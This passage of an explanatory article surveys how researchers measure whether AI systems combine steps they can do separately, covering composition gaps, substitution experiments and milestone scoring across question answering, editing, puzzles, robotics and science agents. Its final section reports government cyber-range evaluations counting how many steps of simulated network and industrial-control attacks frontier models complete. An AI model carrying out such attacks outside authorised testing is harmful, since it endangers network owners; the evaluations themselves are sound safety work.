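| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% and 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the benefit diminished as size increased, and the gap didn't shrink at all between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter version. Press and colleagues had found that the gap didn't shrink with size in the GPT-3 family. Models that reason before answering also had smaller gaps. The gap was 31 points lower for o4-mini than for GPT-4o, but only 10 points lower for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3. Reasoning lets a model write down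 the intermediate result before it answers, which would explain the improvement, but Khandelwal and Pavlick are cautious about the cause because o4-mini is proprietary and may differ from GPT-4o in other ways.

The errors can indicate what went wrong. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three small models correctly answered almost every step of 20 two-step chains when asked about each step separately, but only about half of the whole questions. When they failed, they typically gave the intermediate result, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. One of them, Qwen3-1.7B, correctly answered all 40 single-step questions, but only 12 of the 20 whole questions in one phrasing and 14 in another, so its composition gap was 40% or 30% depending only on the wording.

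Training data may matter too. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) includes questions like "What is the birthday of X's friend?" For individuals the experimenters set aside for testing, models that could name the friend and give the friend's birthday still rarely answered the combined question.

A combined question can be easier than its parts. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models did better on questions that join several concepts with "and" than on questions about the separate concepts. Such a question includes all its conditions, which may give the model more clues, whereas in a chained question the model has to work out the name or number that the second step needs.

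### The context that a step has inside the task

A model doing the whole task has to carry out each step in the presence of the others. Hosseini and colleagues studied the effect of this using problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. They joined 1,200 pairs of problems so that the answer to the first, X, became a number in the second. In one pair, the first problem asks how many female unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, and the answer is 6. The second gives X as the size of one locker in cubic inches and asks for the size of another, and the answer is 48.

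Most of the models had a lower success rate on the pairs than the product of their success rates on the two problems. In four families that offered a cheaper and a more expensive model, this shortfall was 2 to 12 times as large for the cheaper one. GPT-4o mini nearly matched GPT-4o on ordinary GSM8K problems but did much worse on the pairs. Specialised training did not remove the shortfall. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored above 80% on a benchmark of harder, competition-level problems but below 60% on these pairs.

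The experimenters compared several conditions to find the cause. Memorised test answers were an unlikely explanation, because models did about equally well on the original problems and on versions with altered numbers. Some models solved the first problem less often when a second one followed it, and they tended to overlook words such as "each" or "per month". Even after getting the first problem right, models solved the second less often than they did in isolation. An unrelated first problem did little harm. Models struggled when the second problem depended on the first one's answer, and an isolated test removes that dependence by filling in the number.

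Alazraki and colleagues examined tasks whose steps call for different kinds of reasoning. Their benchmark, AgentCoMa, has 180 test questions that each need a commonsense choice and then one arithmetic operation. In a sample question, someone is tidying a garage that contains a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and has to put the electrical items in a weatherproof cabinet. The model has to work out how many items go into it. In one sub-question, the model only has to identify the electrical items. In the other, it is told which items are electrical and has to find the total, which is five.

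They tested 61 models and reported detailed results for 16 of them. On average, these 16 models got both parts right on 80% of the questions but answered only 51% of the whole questions correctly. The composition gap as defined above was therefore at least 36% (29/80), and it would be higher if the models answered some whole questions correctly despite getting a part wrong. The models wrote out their reasoning in these tests, and the difference between the two scores was about as large for models trained specifically to reason as for the others.

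People who took the same test had no such difficulty. They answered both parts correctly for 78.9% of the questions and the whole question correctly for 82.8%. Different people answered the parts and the whole, to keep one answer from giving away another, so these figures can't show whether any individual failed to combine steps they knew.

The 16 models did much better on benchmarks whose steps are all of one kind. On Bamboogle's factual questions, they got both steps right on 53% of the items and the whole question right on 52%. On MultiArith, which uses only arithmetic, the difference was less than one percentage point. Khandelwal and Pavlick found large gaps on similar factual chains, but their models mostly had to answer without writing out steps. These results suggest that written reasoning closes much of the gap on simple factual chains but not on AgentCoMa's mixed questions. Alazraki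 and colleagues found signs that such mixtures are rare in training data, which may be part of the reason.

The whole questions in AgentCoMa are also longer than the commonsense sub-questions, because they include quantities. To measure the effect of this extra text, the experimenters added the quantities to the commonsense sub-questions, where they are irrelevant, and ran the test again. Average accuracy fell from about 88% to 81%. The drop was largest in small models. Accuracy fell from 81.1% to 62.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but only from 93.9% to 91.7% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Missing context therefore makes isolated tests somewhat too easy, but it explains only a minor part of the 29-point difference.

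### One right answer is weak evidence

A model can answer a sub-question correctly once, by guessing or because the wording suited it, without reliably knowing the answer. If it then fails the whole question, it will look as if it can't combine the steps, when the real fault is unreliable knowledge of one of them. This misdiagnosis is more likely when the model gets several attempts at each step. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds. A model with only a 25% chance of getting a step right would pass such a test 90% of the time.

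*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by checking each part twice. Its 390 questions are about when historical events happened, for example which of two inventions came first or which events fell between two others. The model must first correctly and consistently answer several paraphrases of a question about each fact, and then answer each sub-question in isolation. Only items that pass both checks count towards the failure rate.

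Depending on the model, 15% to 44% of the items that passed the usual single check of the sub-questions failed the stricter double check, meaning they involved at least one fact the model didn't reliably know. Including these items raised the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. Most of the failures remained under the double check, so unreliable knowledge accounts for only part of the measured composition gap.

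The double check also lets researchers compare models with similar knowledge. Three models answered the fact questions reliably 88% to 90% of the time. On questions that only required comparing two widely separated dates, Qwen3-8B failed none of 17 eligible items, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 3 of 25, and DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19. The item counts are small because each stricter check leaves fewer items to test.

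These models differ in many ways besides how well they combine facts, so Yu and colleagues also trained copies of a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same questions with different methods. Before training, the model failed 69.8% of the eligible questions that involved four events. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, reduced the failure rate to 24.5%, while training the model to imitate written reasoning raised it to 76.9%. The model's knowledge of the individual facts changed by less than three percentage points in both cases, which is good evidence that combining facts is a separate ability from knowing them.

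Letting the model reason at length had a similar effect. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-8B failed 56.8% of the eligible four-event questions and 92.3% of the eight-event ones. With thinking turned on, it failed 28.6% and 23.1%. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from too little reasoning before answering, which is consistent with the smaller gaps Khandelwal and Pavlick found in reasoning models.

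Even double-checking the sub-tasks doesn't prevent errors in scoring the full task. Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 apparent failures to combine facts and found that in 70 of them the reasoning was substantially correct and the fault was in the answer's format or the scoring.

### Combined edits in late 2026

*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight document-editing agents on 546 single edits to Microsoft Word files and 96 requests that combine several edits. One combined request is to insert a chart below a certain heading and then add data labels to it. Separate tests cover inserting a chart and adding labels. A program checks the finished file for whether each edit took effect and whether the agent left the rest of the document intact.

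Park and colleagues report how often each system succeeded on combined requests when it had passed all the linked isolated tests. They leave out rates based on fewer than five requests, so complete counts exist for four of the systems. The last column of the table adds up those counts to give the composition gap.

| System | Single edits passed | Combined requests passed | Combined requests with all parts passed alone | Of these, failed |
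|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.5% | 84.4% | 77 | 9 (12%) |
| GPT-5.6 | 67.6% | 61.5% | 44 | 15 (34%) |
| Kimi K3 | 63.4% | 53.1% | 40 | 10 (25%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.9% | 40.6% | 42 | 18 (43%) |

All four systems still had a gap, although Claude Opus 5's was small. Three people who did the same tasks passed 85.2% of the single edits and 69.4% of the combined requests, a much larger drop than Claude Opus 5's. Unlike in AgentCoMa, people also found the combination harder. A combined request contains more than three edits on average, and one mistake is enough to fail it.

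Some failures in the last column come from missing or unreadable files, which the scoring counts as failed requests. Such files made up 18.4% of all GPT-5.6's results. Where the program could check GPT-5.6's individual edits inside a combined request, 92% to 100% of the edits that had passed alone passed again, depending on the type of request. GPT-5.6's 34% gap therefore probably overstates its difficulty in combining edits.

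Across all eight systems, edits that had passed alone failed most often in requests where edits interact through the layout of the page, for example when an agent has to position a shape and then align it. In these requests, 28.1% of such edits failed, compared with between 4.8% and 8.8% in the other types of request. Rotating a shape was among the least reliable operations, and systems that could do it alone did it correctly in fewer than half of the combined requests.

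A system can also pass a combined request after failing one of its parts on its own. GPT-5.6 passed 59 combined requests, and for 30 of them it had failed at least one of the linked isolated tests. The proportion is about the same as for the question-answering systems of 2020, but a shortcut is a less likely explanation here because the program checks every requested edit in the finished file. One reason for the mismatch is that the isolated tests cover several settings of each command, and a system has to pass them all, including settings the combined request doesn't use. Missing files also lower the isolated results. In one case GPT-5.6 failed a task that only asked it to insert an equation, then inserted one correctly as part of a longer request.

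## Supplying the correct result for one step

Isolated tests can show that a system fails at a step, but not how much that failure lowers the score on the whole task. In a substitution experiment, the tester measures this by replacing the result of one step with a correct one, running the other steps as usual, and recording how much the end-to-end score changes.

The two models from the earlier example each answer 60 of 100 film questions correctly. The tester then adds the director's name to every question, so one question becomes "In which year was Wally Van, the director of *Rough Going*, born?" The first model's only mistakes were wrong directors, so it should now answer all 100 correctly. The second model already identified every director correctly, so its score should stay at 60.

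The method comes from work on systems with separate components. In 2011 Parikh and Zitnick had human subjects do the work of single components in programs that detect people in photographs, to find the weakest component. Ng's ceiling analysis is similar, but an engineer supplies perfect output for the first component, then for the first two, and so on. The rise in the system's accuracy at each stage shows how much a perfect version of the newly replaced component could add.

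### Correcting a captioning system

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) tested corrections on a system that captions photographs using three components in sequence. First, a visual detector lists words for what is in the picture, from a vocabulary of 1,000, and scores each word. A language model then turns the words into 500 likely captions without receiving the picture. Finally, a reranker compares these captions with the picture and picks one.

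The experimenters simulated improvements to a component by paying crowdworkers to correct its output, then passing the corrected output to the next component. The workers added and deleted words in the detector's list, removed captions that made no sense or read badly, and chose the best of the reranker's top ten. Workers also rated the final captions from 1 to 5, and a caption counted as satisfactory if a majority gave it 4 or 5. The test covered 1,000 photographs, and the full set of corrections cost at most $1,850.

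| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% | |
| Detector: objects only | 69.1% | +11.3 |
| Detector: activities only | 57.1% | −0.7 |
| Detector: objects and activities | 68.0% | +10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | +1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | +15.8 |
| All three components | 86.9% | +29.1 |

The system's designers had assumed that the detector was the component most worth improving, but correcting the reranker helped more.

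The number of faults in a component's output was a poor predictor of how much correcting them would help. Workers rejected 27% of the top-ten captions as nonsensical or badly written, but removing such captions added only 1.5 points. Most captions with bad language also had other faults, which correcting the language model couldn't fix.

Correcting the reranker alone can bring only a limited gain, because for 19.2% of the photographs most workers found no caption in the top ten that fitted well. Even a perfect choice among the ten would leave about a fifth of the captions unsatisfactory. Correcting all three components exceeded that limit, presumably because the earlier corrections put better captions on the list.

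All these gains come from corrections by people, so they show roughly how much a near-perfect component would improve the system, but not how hard it would be to build one. Nushi and colleagues suggest also testing imperfect fixes by feeding in only some of the workers' corrections.

### Corrections that make the result worse

Correcting the detected activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. A drop this small could be chance, but the ratings for language and common sense also fell, as did all five automatic scores that compare the captions with ones written by people.

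The cause seems to be the next component, the language model. It builds captions from word combinations that are common in its training data, and it often can't fit a corrected activity into a sensible sentence. One result was "A woman holding an office". In another case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers corrected the list, the caption got worse. A bear in glasses is an unlikely combination for the language model, so it produced a caption about a person instead.

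Nushi and colleagues describe such components as entangled, meaning that changing or judging one involves the others. This makes blame hard to assign even when nobody corrects anything. For example, one caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture, and each component contributed to the mistake. The detector listed the word with a low score, the language model built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker picked that sentence despite the low score.

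Correcting two components together can reveal a dependence that separate corrections miss. If "gain" means the score after a correction minus the score without it, then for components A and B

interaction = gain(A and B) − gain(A) − gain(B).

Suppose correcting the detector alone adds nothing because the language model can't use the new words, and correcting the language model alone adds nothing because it still receives the wrong words. If correcting both adds 20 points, the interaction is 20 points. An engineer who had tried only one correction at a time would have abandoned two useful improvements. A negative interaction can arise when either correction alone is enough to fix many of the same items.

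In the captioning system, the three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the joint gain of 29.1, so on average the corrections didn't block or duplicate one another much. Entanglement did determine the result for particular photographs, however. Testing every combination of k components takes 2ᵏ runs, so each added component doubles the number of runs.

### Seeing and reasoning in visual puzzles

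A tester can put the correct result of a step into the prompt, even though a single model has no component that an engineer can take out and correct. Sinha and colleagues did this with the running sum by rewriting a model's earlier answers. The same approach can help distinguish errors in seeing from errors in reasoning.

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver must find the rule that connects them and apply it to a new grid. People find the puzzles easy, but models long struggled with them, which many researchers took as evidence of weak reasoning. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, proposed that models failed mostly because they misread the images.

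They split each puzzle into two stages. First, a model describes each image separately, so that no description can draw on a pattern across several images. Then a model receives the images and the descriptions and solves the puzzle. Nobody corrects the descriptions, so this substitution is looser than the one in the captioning study. The second stage gets a better result for the seeing step, but that result may still be wrong.

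The experimenters used three tests that are similar to ARC but simpler. When GPT-4o wrote its own descriptions first, its score rose from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC, which has small grids, and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO, where the model must judge whether a drawing shares a concept with a set of examples. In the third test, ACRE, the model sees which objects make a board light up and must predict whether a new set would do so. On ACRE, the experimenters also combined a weak model, LLaVA-1.5, with the stronger GPT-4o.

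| Who describes the images | Who solves the puzzle | Score on ACRE |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5 | 82.5% |
| Nobody | GPT-4o | 93% |

The second and third rows differ only in the source of the descriptions, but the score is 48 points higher in the third. With good descriptions, the weak model came within 10.5 points of the strong one, so most of the difference between the two models on this test seems to lie in how well they read the images. The rise from 22% to 34.5% is harder to interpret because each question has three possible answers, and guessing would give about 34.5% if each question is scored separately.

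Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on samples of 50 or 100 puzzles and recorded the first step that went wrong in each failure.

| Test and setup | Puzzles failed | First error in seeing | First error in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, images only | 44 of 50 | 39 | 5 |
| Mini-ARC, with descriptions | 37 of 50 | 24 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, images only | 38 of 100 | 32 | 6 |
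| Bongard-LOGO, with descriptions | 27 of 100 | 13 | 14 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5, images only | 38 of 50 | 32 | 6 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5, own descriptions | 32 of 50 | 25 | 7 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5, GPT-4o's descriptions | 9 of 50 | 0 | 9 |

With images only, 103 of the 120 failures began with a misread image. Perfect vision might not have prevented all of them, because a model that misreads the examples may also be unable to find the rule, and the count includes only the first error in each failure. On Mini-ARC, the descriptions removed 15 errors in seeing, but the number of failed puzzles fell by only seven because errors in reasoning rose by eight.

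The descriptions may also supply part of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues prompted the describing model to look for things that people notice naturally, such as objects, colours and shapes, and the puzzles' rules are about these same things. Dividing a grid into a green shape and a small block in the corner is already one of the choices that lead to the rule. The researchers attribute the whole gain to easier perception because each description covers only one image. This keeps patterns across images out of the descriptions, but not the choice of features. The problem is smallest on ACRE, where the objects are distinct and the difficulty lies in comparing images. The model also writes more before it answers, which can help in itself.

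A model can also be given the exact grid as text, with a number for each colour, so that it doesn't have to read the grid from an image. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared images with text on 480 ARC-like puzzles, each built around a simple concept such as "inside and outside". With access to programming tools, o3 solved 29.2% of the puzzles from images and 75.6% from text. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 5.8% from images and 60.4% from text. People solved 73% from images.

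The models also had to state the rule, and the team judged whether it matched the one the puzzle's designers intended. With images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. Misreading the image can therefore lead a model to draw the wrong grid even when it has found the rule. The models often got the size of the grid wrong, for instance.

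Text input produced the opposite mismatch, in which a correct grid came with a faulty rule. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that the designers hadn't intended, compared with about 7% for people, although the team couldn't classify roughly a fifth of the human rules. In one puzzle, the task was to remove the top and bottom objects, but Gemini's rule sorted the shapes by size and then by the number that stood for their colour. Those numbers are arbitrary and don't appear in the images. Text therefore removed the difficulty of seeing but also made a new shortcut possible, so the rise in scores overstates how well the models do the reasoning the puzzles were meant to test.

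Both studies are consistent with the view that poor perception limited these models' performance. But the models are old, and newer ones have nearly solved ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC. The error counts come from GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 and may not apply to current models.

### Three levels of help on mathematics problems

In September 2026, *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, by Wang and colleagues, introduced OracleLadder, a test that combines substitution with isolated tests. For each mathematics problem, a strong model (GPT-5.4 Thinking) reads the problem and its solution and writes a roadmap, a list of milestones with an answer to each. The final step stays hidden because its answer is practically the answer to the whole problem. A program checks whether each answer is mathematically equivalent to the recorded one.

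The model under test gets eight attempts at each of the following, and one correct attempt counts as success:

1. each milestone by itself;
2. the whole problem without help;
3. the whole problem with the roadmap but no answers;
4. the whole problem with the roadmap and the answer to every milestone.

Problems that the model solves without help need no diagnosis. The results place each remaining problem in one of five groups. The table gives the range across six models: gpt-oss-20b, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and three versions of Qwen3-8B.

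| Gap | All milestones solved alone? | Help that solves the whole problem | Share of the 354 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap | Yes | Roadmap | 7–12% |
| Milestone execution | Yes | Roadmap and answers | 2–7% |
| Composition | Yes | None | 33–48% |
| Missing milestone | No | Roadmap, with or without answers | 2–4% |
| Capability | No | None | 6–16% |

The composition row shows the strict composition gap, which is the share of all problems that a model fails even though it can do every tested step and is given the steps and their answers. It was the largest gap for all six models. The ordinary composition gap also counts problems that a model can solve with help, and its denominator includes only problems whose parts the model solved. For example, gpt-oss-20b solved all the milestones of 306 problems but failed 165 of them without help, a composition gap of 54%. It solved 33 of the 165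 when given the roadmap and another 14 when given the answers. The remaining 118 make up its strict composition gap, which is 33% of all 354 problems.

A model might do better with a roadmap just because the longer prompt leads it to work in steps, or because it gets eight more attempts. The team therefore also tried a roadmap from a different problem, general advice on breaking problems down, and the right roadmap with wrong answers. For three of the models, the table shows how many of the 354 problems each one solved in each condition. The Qwen model is a version the team had trained partly on milestones.

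| Help | Qwen3-8B, trained on milestones | gpt-oss-20b | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 161 | 143 |
| Roadmap from another problem | 78 | 163 | 140 |
| General advice | 96 | 164 | 152 |
| Right roadmap | 123 | 183 | 169 |
| Right roadmap, wrong answers | 119 | 187 | 160 |
| Right roadmap, right answers | 140 | 194 | 163 |

All six models did better with the right roadmap than with either the wrong roadmap or the general advice, so the content of the roadmap matters. The evidence that the correctness of the answers matters is weaker. For gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V3.1, right answers were not clearly better than wrong ones, perhaps because strong models can detect and correct a wrong intermediate result when they have room to reason. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved slightly fewer problems with the roadmap and right answers than with the roadmap alone.

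More help occasionally hurt in programming as well. In a pilot with ten coding problems, the milestones were helper functions, small pieces of code that the full program can use. Qwen3-8B passed 6.5% of its attempts without help, 41.2% with a plan of the helpers and 88.8% with working helpers. But on one problem, it passed seven of eight attempts with the plan and two of eight with the working helpers.

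Testing models at several levels of help can rank them differently from a single score. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest success rate per unaided attempt, at 28.4% compared with 25.7% for gpt-oss-20b. But gpt-oss-20b solved 60.5% of the problems at some level of help, compared with 51.7% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

### How much of the gap is real

A strict composition gap of 33–48% sounds like strong evidence that models can't combine steps. Much of it has other causes.

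Some of each model's strict composition gap comes from grading errors. The checking program reads only certain answer formats, and some of the recorded answers are garbled or wrong. GPT-5.5 reviewed the failures and attributed 22–29% of the gap to such errors. Removing them leaves a gap of 24–37%, still the largest of the five for every model. This correction is rough, because GPT-5.5 and two of the authors agreed about grading errors on only 51 of the 74 problems they had both reviewed. GPT-5.5 flagged only six of the 20 problems that the authors blamed on grading.

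The two authors examined 100 problems that the milestone-trained Qwen model failed to solve at every level of help. They judged that the roadmap left out a necessary step in 50 and that grading was at fault in 26. They attributed only 18 to the model being unable to combine steps.

When the same model tried those 18 problems again, it solved 11 at some level of help, including six with no help. This shows that a model may still be able to solve a problem after eight failed attempts.

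The team then gave Qwen3-8B (with thinking turned off) and gpt-oss-20b the 18 problems, along with the roadmap and all the answers, and graded the responses by hand. The milestone-trained model was no longer available. Qwen3-8B solved 16 of the 18 problems at least once in eight attempts, and gpt-oss-20b solved all 18. Five of the problems had defective recorded answers.

One of the two problems that Qwen3-8B failed completely had wrong milestone answers. Qwen3-8B used them and got a wrong result, while gpt-oss-20b detected the contradiction in several of its eight attempts and reached the correct answer in seven. In such a case, the experiment introduces an error that the more capable model ignores.

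The other problem is a clear failure to combine steps. Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts when it got them alone. Given both answers, it still failed the whole problem eight times, giving the area as 5 or 65/4 instead of 19/4. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b succeeded in six of eight attempts. The retest therefore shows that this failure exists, but gives no reason to think that the failure affects a quarter or more of the problems.

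The choice of problems also inflates the gap, because the team selected problems that showed a gap in one model, the Qwen3-8B base model. The team started with 1,024 problems that had valid roadmaps and kept only those that this model never solved in full in eight attempts, but whose milestones it each solved at least once. It then dropped problems with fewer than two milestones, which left 354. The other models were not used in the selection and still showed large gaps, but they were tested on the same selected problems.

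On two other collections, the team kept every problem that Qwen3-8B failed four times, whether or not it could solve the milestones. The strict composition gap covered none of the 35 problems from MATH500, a standard benchmark, and only one of 38 from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Qwen3-8B could rarely solve all the milestones for these problems, so most failures fell into the capability and missing-milestone groups. Those roadmaps also had more than twice as many milestones. Rewriting the roadmaps changes the labels.

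The benefit of a roadmap held up much better. On the AIME problems, Qwen3-8B solved two without help, five with a wrong roadmap or general advice, and 17 with the right roadmap. Adding the milestone answers didn't improve on this, as the model solved 15. The main obstacle seems to be finding a roadmap, and a model that has one can often work out the intermediate results itself.

### Ideal evidence and ready-made plans

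Supplying a correct result can also skip useful work that the system does while producing its own. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot et al., 2026) tested eleven models on chemistry questions that take one to four linked facts to answer. In one condition, the models received exactly the paragraphs that the question's author had used to write the question. In another, they searched a collection of documents themselves, up to five times, and wrote a partial answer before each new query.

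The models averaged 80.9% with their own searches, 69.1% with the ideal paragraphs, and 37.2% without any documents. All eleven did better with their own searches than with the ideal paragraphs, even though one would expect ideal evidence to be the upper limit, since it amounts to a perfect search.

Most of the difference probably comes from writing down intermediate results rather than from searching. The search procedure made the model do this, whereas a model that received the ideal paragraphs could answer at once, and GPT-4o then wrote only about ten tokens on average. When Astaraki and colleagues asked three models to reason step by step over the ideal paragraphs, the gap shrank by about four-fifths.

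| Model | Ideal evidence | Ideal evidence with written steps | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% |

Searching still has an advantage of three to four points. The amount of writing doesn't fully explain it, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking wrote more when given the ideal paragraphs than during its own search. Taking the facts one at a time may help, as Astaraki and colleagues believe. The search may also have found useful passages beyond the minimum in the ideal evidence. In either case, the first comparison changed both the evidence and the way the model worked through it, so it can't measure the value of perfect evidence.

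Search was not better on every question, either. Mistral Large gained only 2.7 points overall. It answered about 14% of all the questions correctly only when it searched, and roughly 11% correctly only when it was given the ideal paragraphs.

The phone-agent study *Same Tasks, Different Apps* supplied a plan instead of evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a short list of sub-goals from the user's instruction alone, without access to the app. Five agents attempted each task with and without the list. If the agents failed mainly because they couldn't work out what to do, the list should have helped considerably.

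The list had a small and inconsistent effect. In five categories of app, including messages, maps and clocks, success rose from 37.8% to 40.9%. In the other five, including notes, music and calendars, it fell from 18.3% to 14.8%, with a drop of 7.3 points on calendar tasks. Even where the average rose, 193 runs that had succeeded without the list failed with it, while 265 that had failed succeeded, though some of these changes would occur between any two runs.

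The agents still had to find each button on the screen, and a general plan doesn't help with that. In the categories where the list of sub-goals helped, success rose by 6.2 points on the apps of an established benchmark and by only 2.3 points on less familiar ones, although the uncertainty in both figures is large. Planning may still have been important despite the small effect, because the lists didn't come from a verified solution. A run that failed both with and without a list may have failed because the sub-goals were wrong or incomplete.

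## Counting completed steps in capability evaluations

In milestone scoring, an evaluator divides a long task into steps with checkable results, lets a system work without help, and reports how many steps it completes as well as whether it finishes the task. The count is most useful when no system finishes, because every end-to-end score is then zero, even though one system may complete two steps and another twenty. Safety evaluators use these counts to track models' progress towards dangerous abilities, and sometimes to argue that a model can't yet do something dangerous.

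### What an average hides

Suppose two agents each make ten attempts at filing an expense claim, which takes ten steps in a fixed order and ends with submitting the form. Agent A fails to log in on two attempts and completes every step on the other eight. Agent B always completes eight steps and then fails to attach the receipts.

| Agent | Steps completed | Average | Claims submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
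| A | 10 on eight attempts, 0 on two | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| B | 8 on every attempt | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The averages are the same, but trying again will usually rescue Agent A and will never rescue Agent B.

If a task has m steps in a fixed order and a system completes a fraction a of them on average, its end-to-end success rate is at most a. As with separately tested sub-tasks, the rate is at least 1 − m(1 − a), and it equals this lower bound when every failed attempt stops one step short. The average therefore proves that some attempts succeeded only if it is above m − 1 steps, or nine in a ten-step task. For a given a, the range of possible success rates is wider for longer tasks.

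### A physics analysis in twelve steps

*DrSai* (He, Jiang et al., 2026) describes a group of cooperating agents that analyses data from BESIII, a particle detector in Beijing. A physicist asks in ordinary language for a branching fraction, the share of a particle's decays that produce a particular set of other particles. The system divides the work into twelve sub-tasks, including writing a program to select the relevant collisions, running it on a computing cluster, plotting a chosen quantity, fitting a curve to the data and calculating the result.

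The paper compares eight language models on ten requests, with ten attempts at each. An agent that failed a sub-task could retry it up to nine times. For each sub-task, the researchers report how often a model succeeded within the permitted retries. With only one retry, models did worst at four sub-tasks: preparing the cluster jobs, writing the plot settings, writing the fit settings, and writing the code for the final calculation. The settings were hard partly because they had to use variable names from earlier steps, and models often chose invalid or irrelevant ones.

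More retries removed many of these failures, so a model's count of completed steps depends on how many retries the evaluator allows. But GPT-4o, which called the right tools with badly structured inputs, stayed stuck on some sub-tasks even after nine retries.

The overall success rate is harder to interpret. He and colleagues count a run as successful if it produces both the plot and the fit, but these are the seventh and ninth steps. The last three steps are writing the calculation, running it and summarising the work. A run can therefore count as a success without producing the branching fraction that the physicist asked for.

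The milestones check only whether each step produced a usable output, so a system can complete the calculation and still get a wrong result. In a separate check on simulated data with known answers, the system's results agreed well with the true values for the ten main decays. For a decay that produced an extra pair of pions, however, its branching fraction was about 55% too high. He and colleagues attribute the error to background events that biased an efficiency estimate, which the system's logic doesn't handle.

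### A robot in a car showroom

Milestones don't have to form a strict sequence. In *DeepInsight*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated humanoid robot that has to find a visitor in a car showroom, greet them and ask what help they need. When the visitor asks about "the car in front of me", the robot must go to that car and present it using speech and gestures. The evaluation checked 14 criteria in each of 96 episodes. The table gives six of the criteria.

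| Criterion | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Robot understands the task | 94.8% |
| Robot reaches the visitor | 77.1% |
| Robot selects the right car | 74.0% |
| Robot reaches the car | 70.8% |
| Robot carries out the presentation | 91.7% |
| Robot avoids collisions | 82.3% |
| All 14 criteria in the same episode | 60.4% |

Every criterion has a higher success rate than the whole task, which an episode passes only by meeting all 14 criteria. Li and colleagues call this difference a composition gap. In question answering, the term refers to cases where a model passes every part but still fails the whole, which can't happen here.

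The robot's failures on different criteria also often occur in the same episodes. If the 14 criteria were independent, the robot would succeed in only about 10% of episodes. It actually succeeds six times as often, probably because one early mistake often makes it fail several criteria at once.

The criteria can also give credit for useless work. The robot gave its presentation in 88 episodes but reached the car properly in only 68, so in at least 20 episodes it gave the presentation without having reached the right position. An average over all 14 criteria would count those presentations as progress.

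### The cyber ranges of 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks by counting the milestones they reach. It runs the models on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A chart described in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* groups the steps under nine named milestones, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network.

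In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete runs. Claude Mythos Preview finished three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps but never finished, so counting only complete runs would have given it the same score as a model that couldn't take the first step.

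Ten attempts that average 22 steps could include anywhere from zero to six complete runs. Mythos Preview finished three, so its other seven attempts must have averaged about 18 steps. GPT-5.5 also averaged around 22 steps and finished two of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A difference of one run in ten is too small to rank the two models.

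A step count shows where an attack stopped but gives little indication of why. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The institute notes that a model may stall because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't sustain a long plan. A substitution experiment that starts new runs just after the difficult step would help separate these explanations.

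A model that gets stuck also leaves the later steps untested. The institute's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary computer systems, so the institute declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

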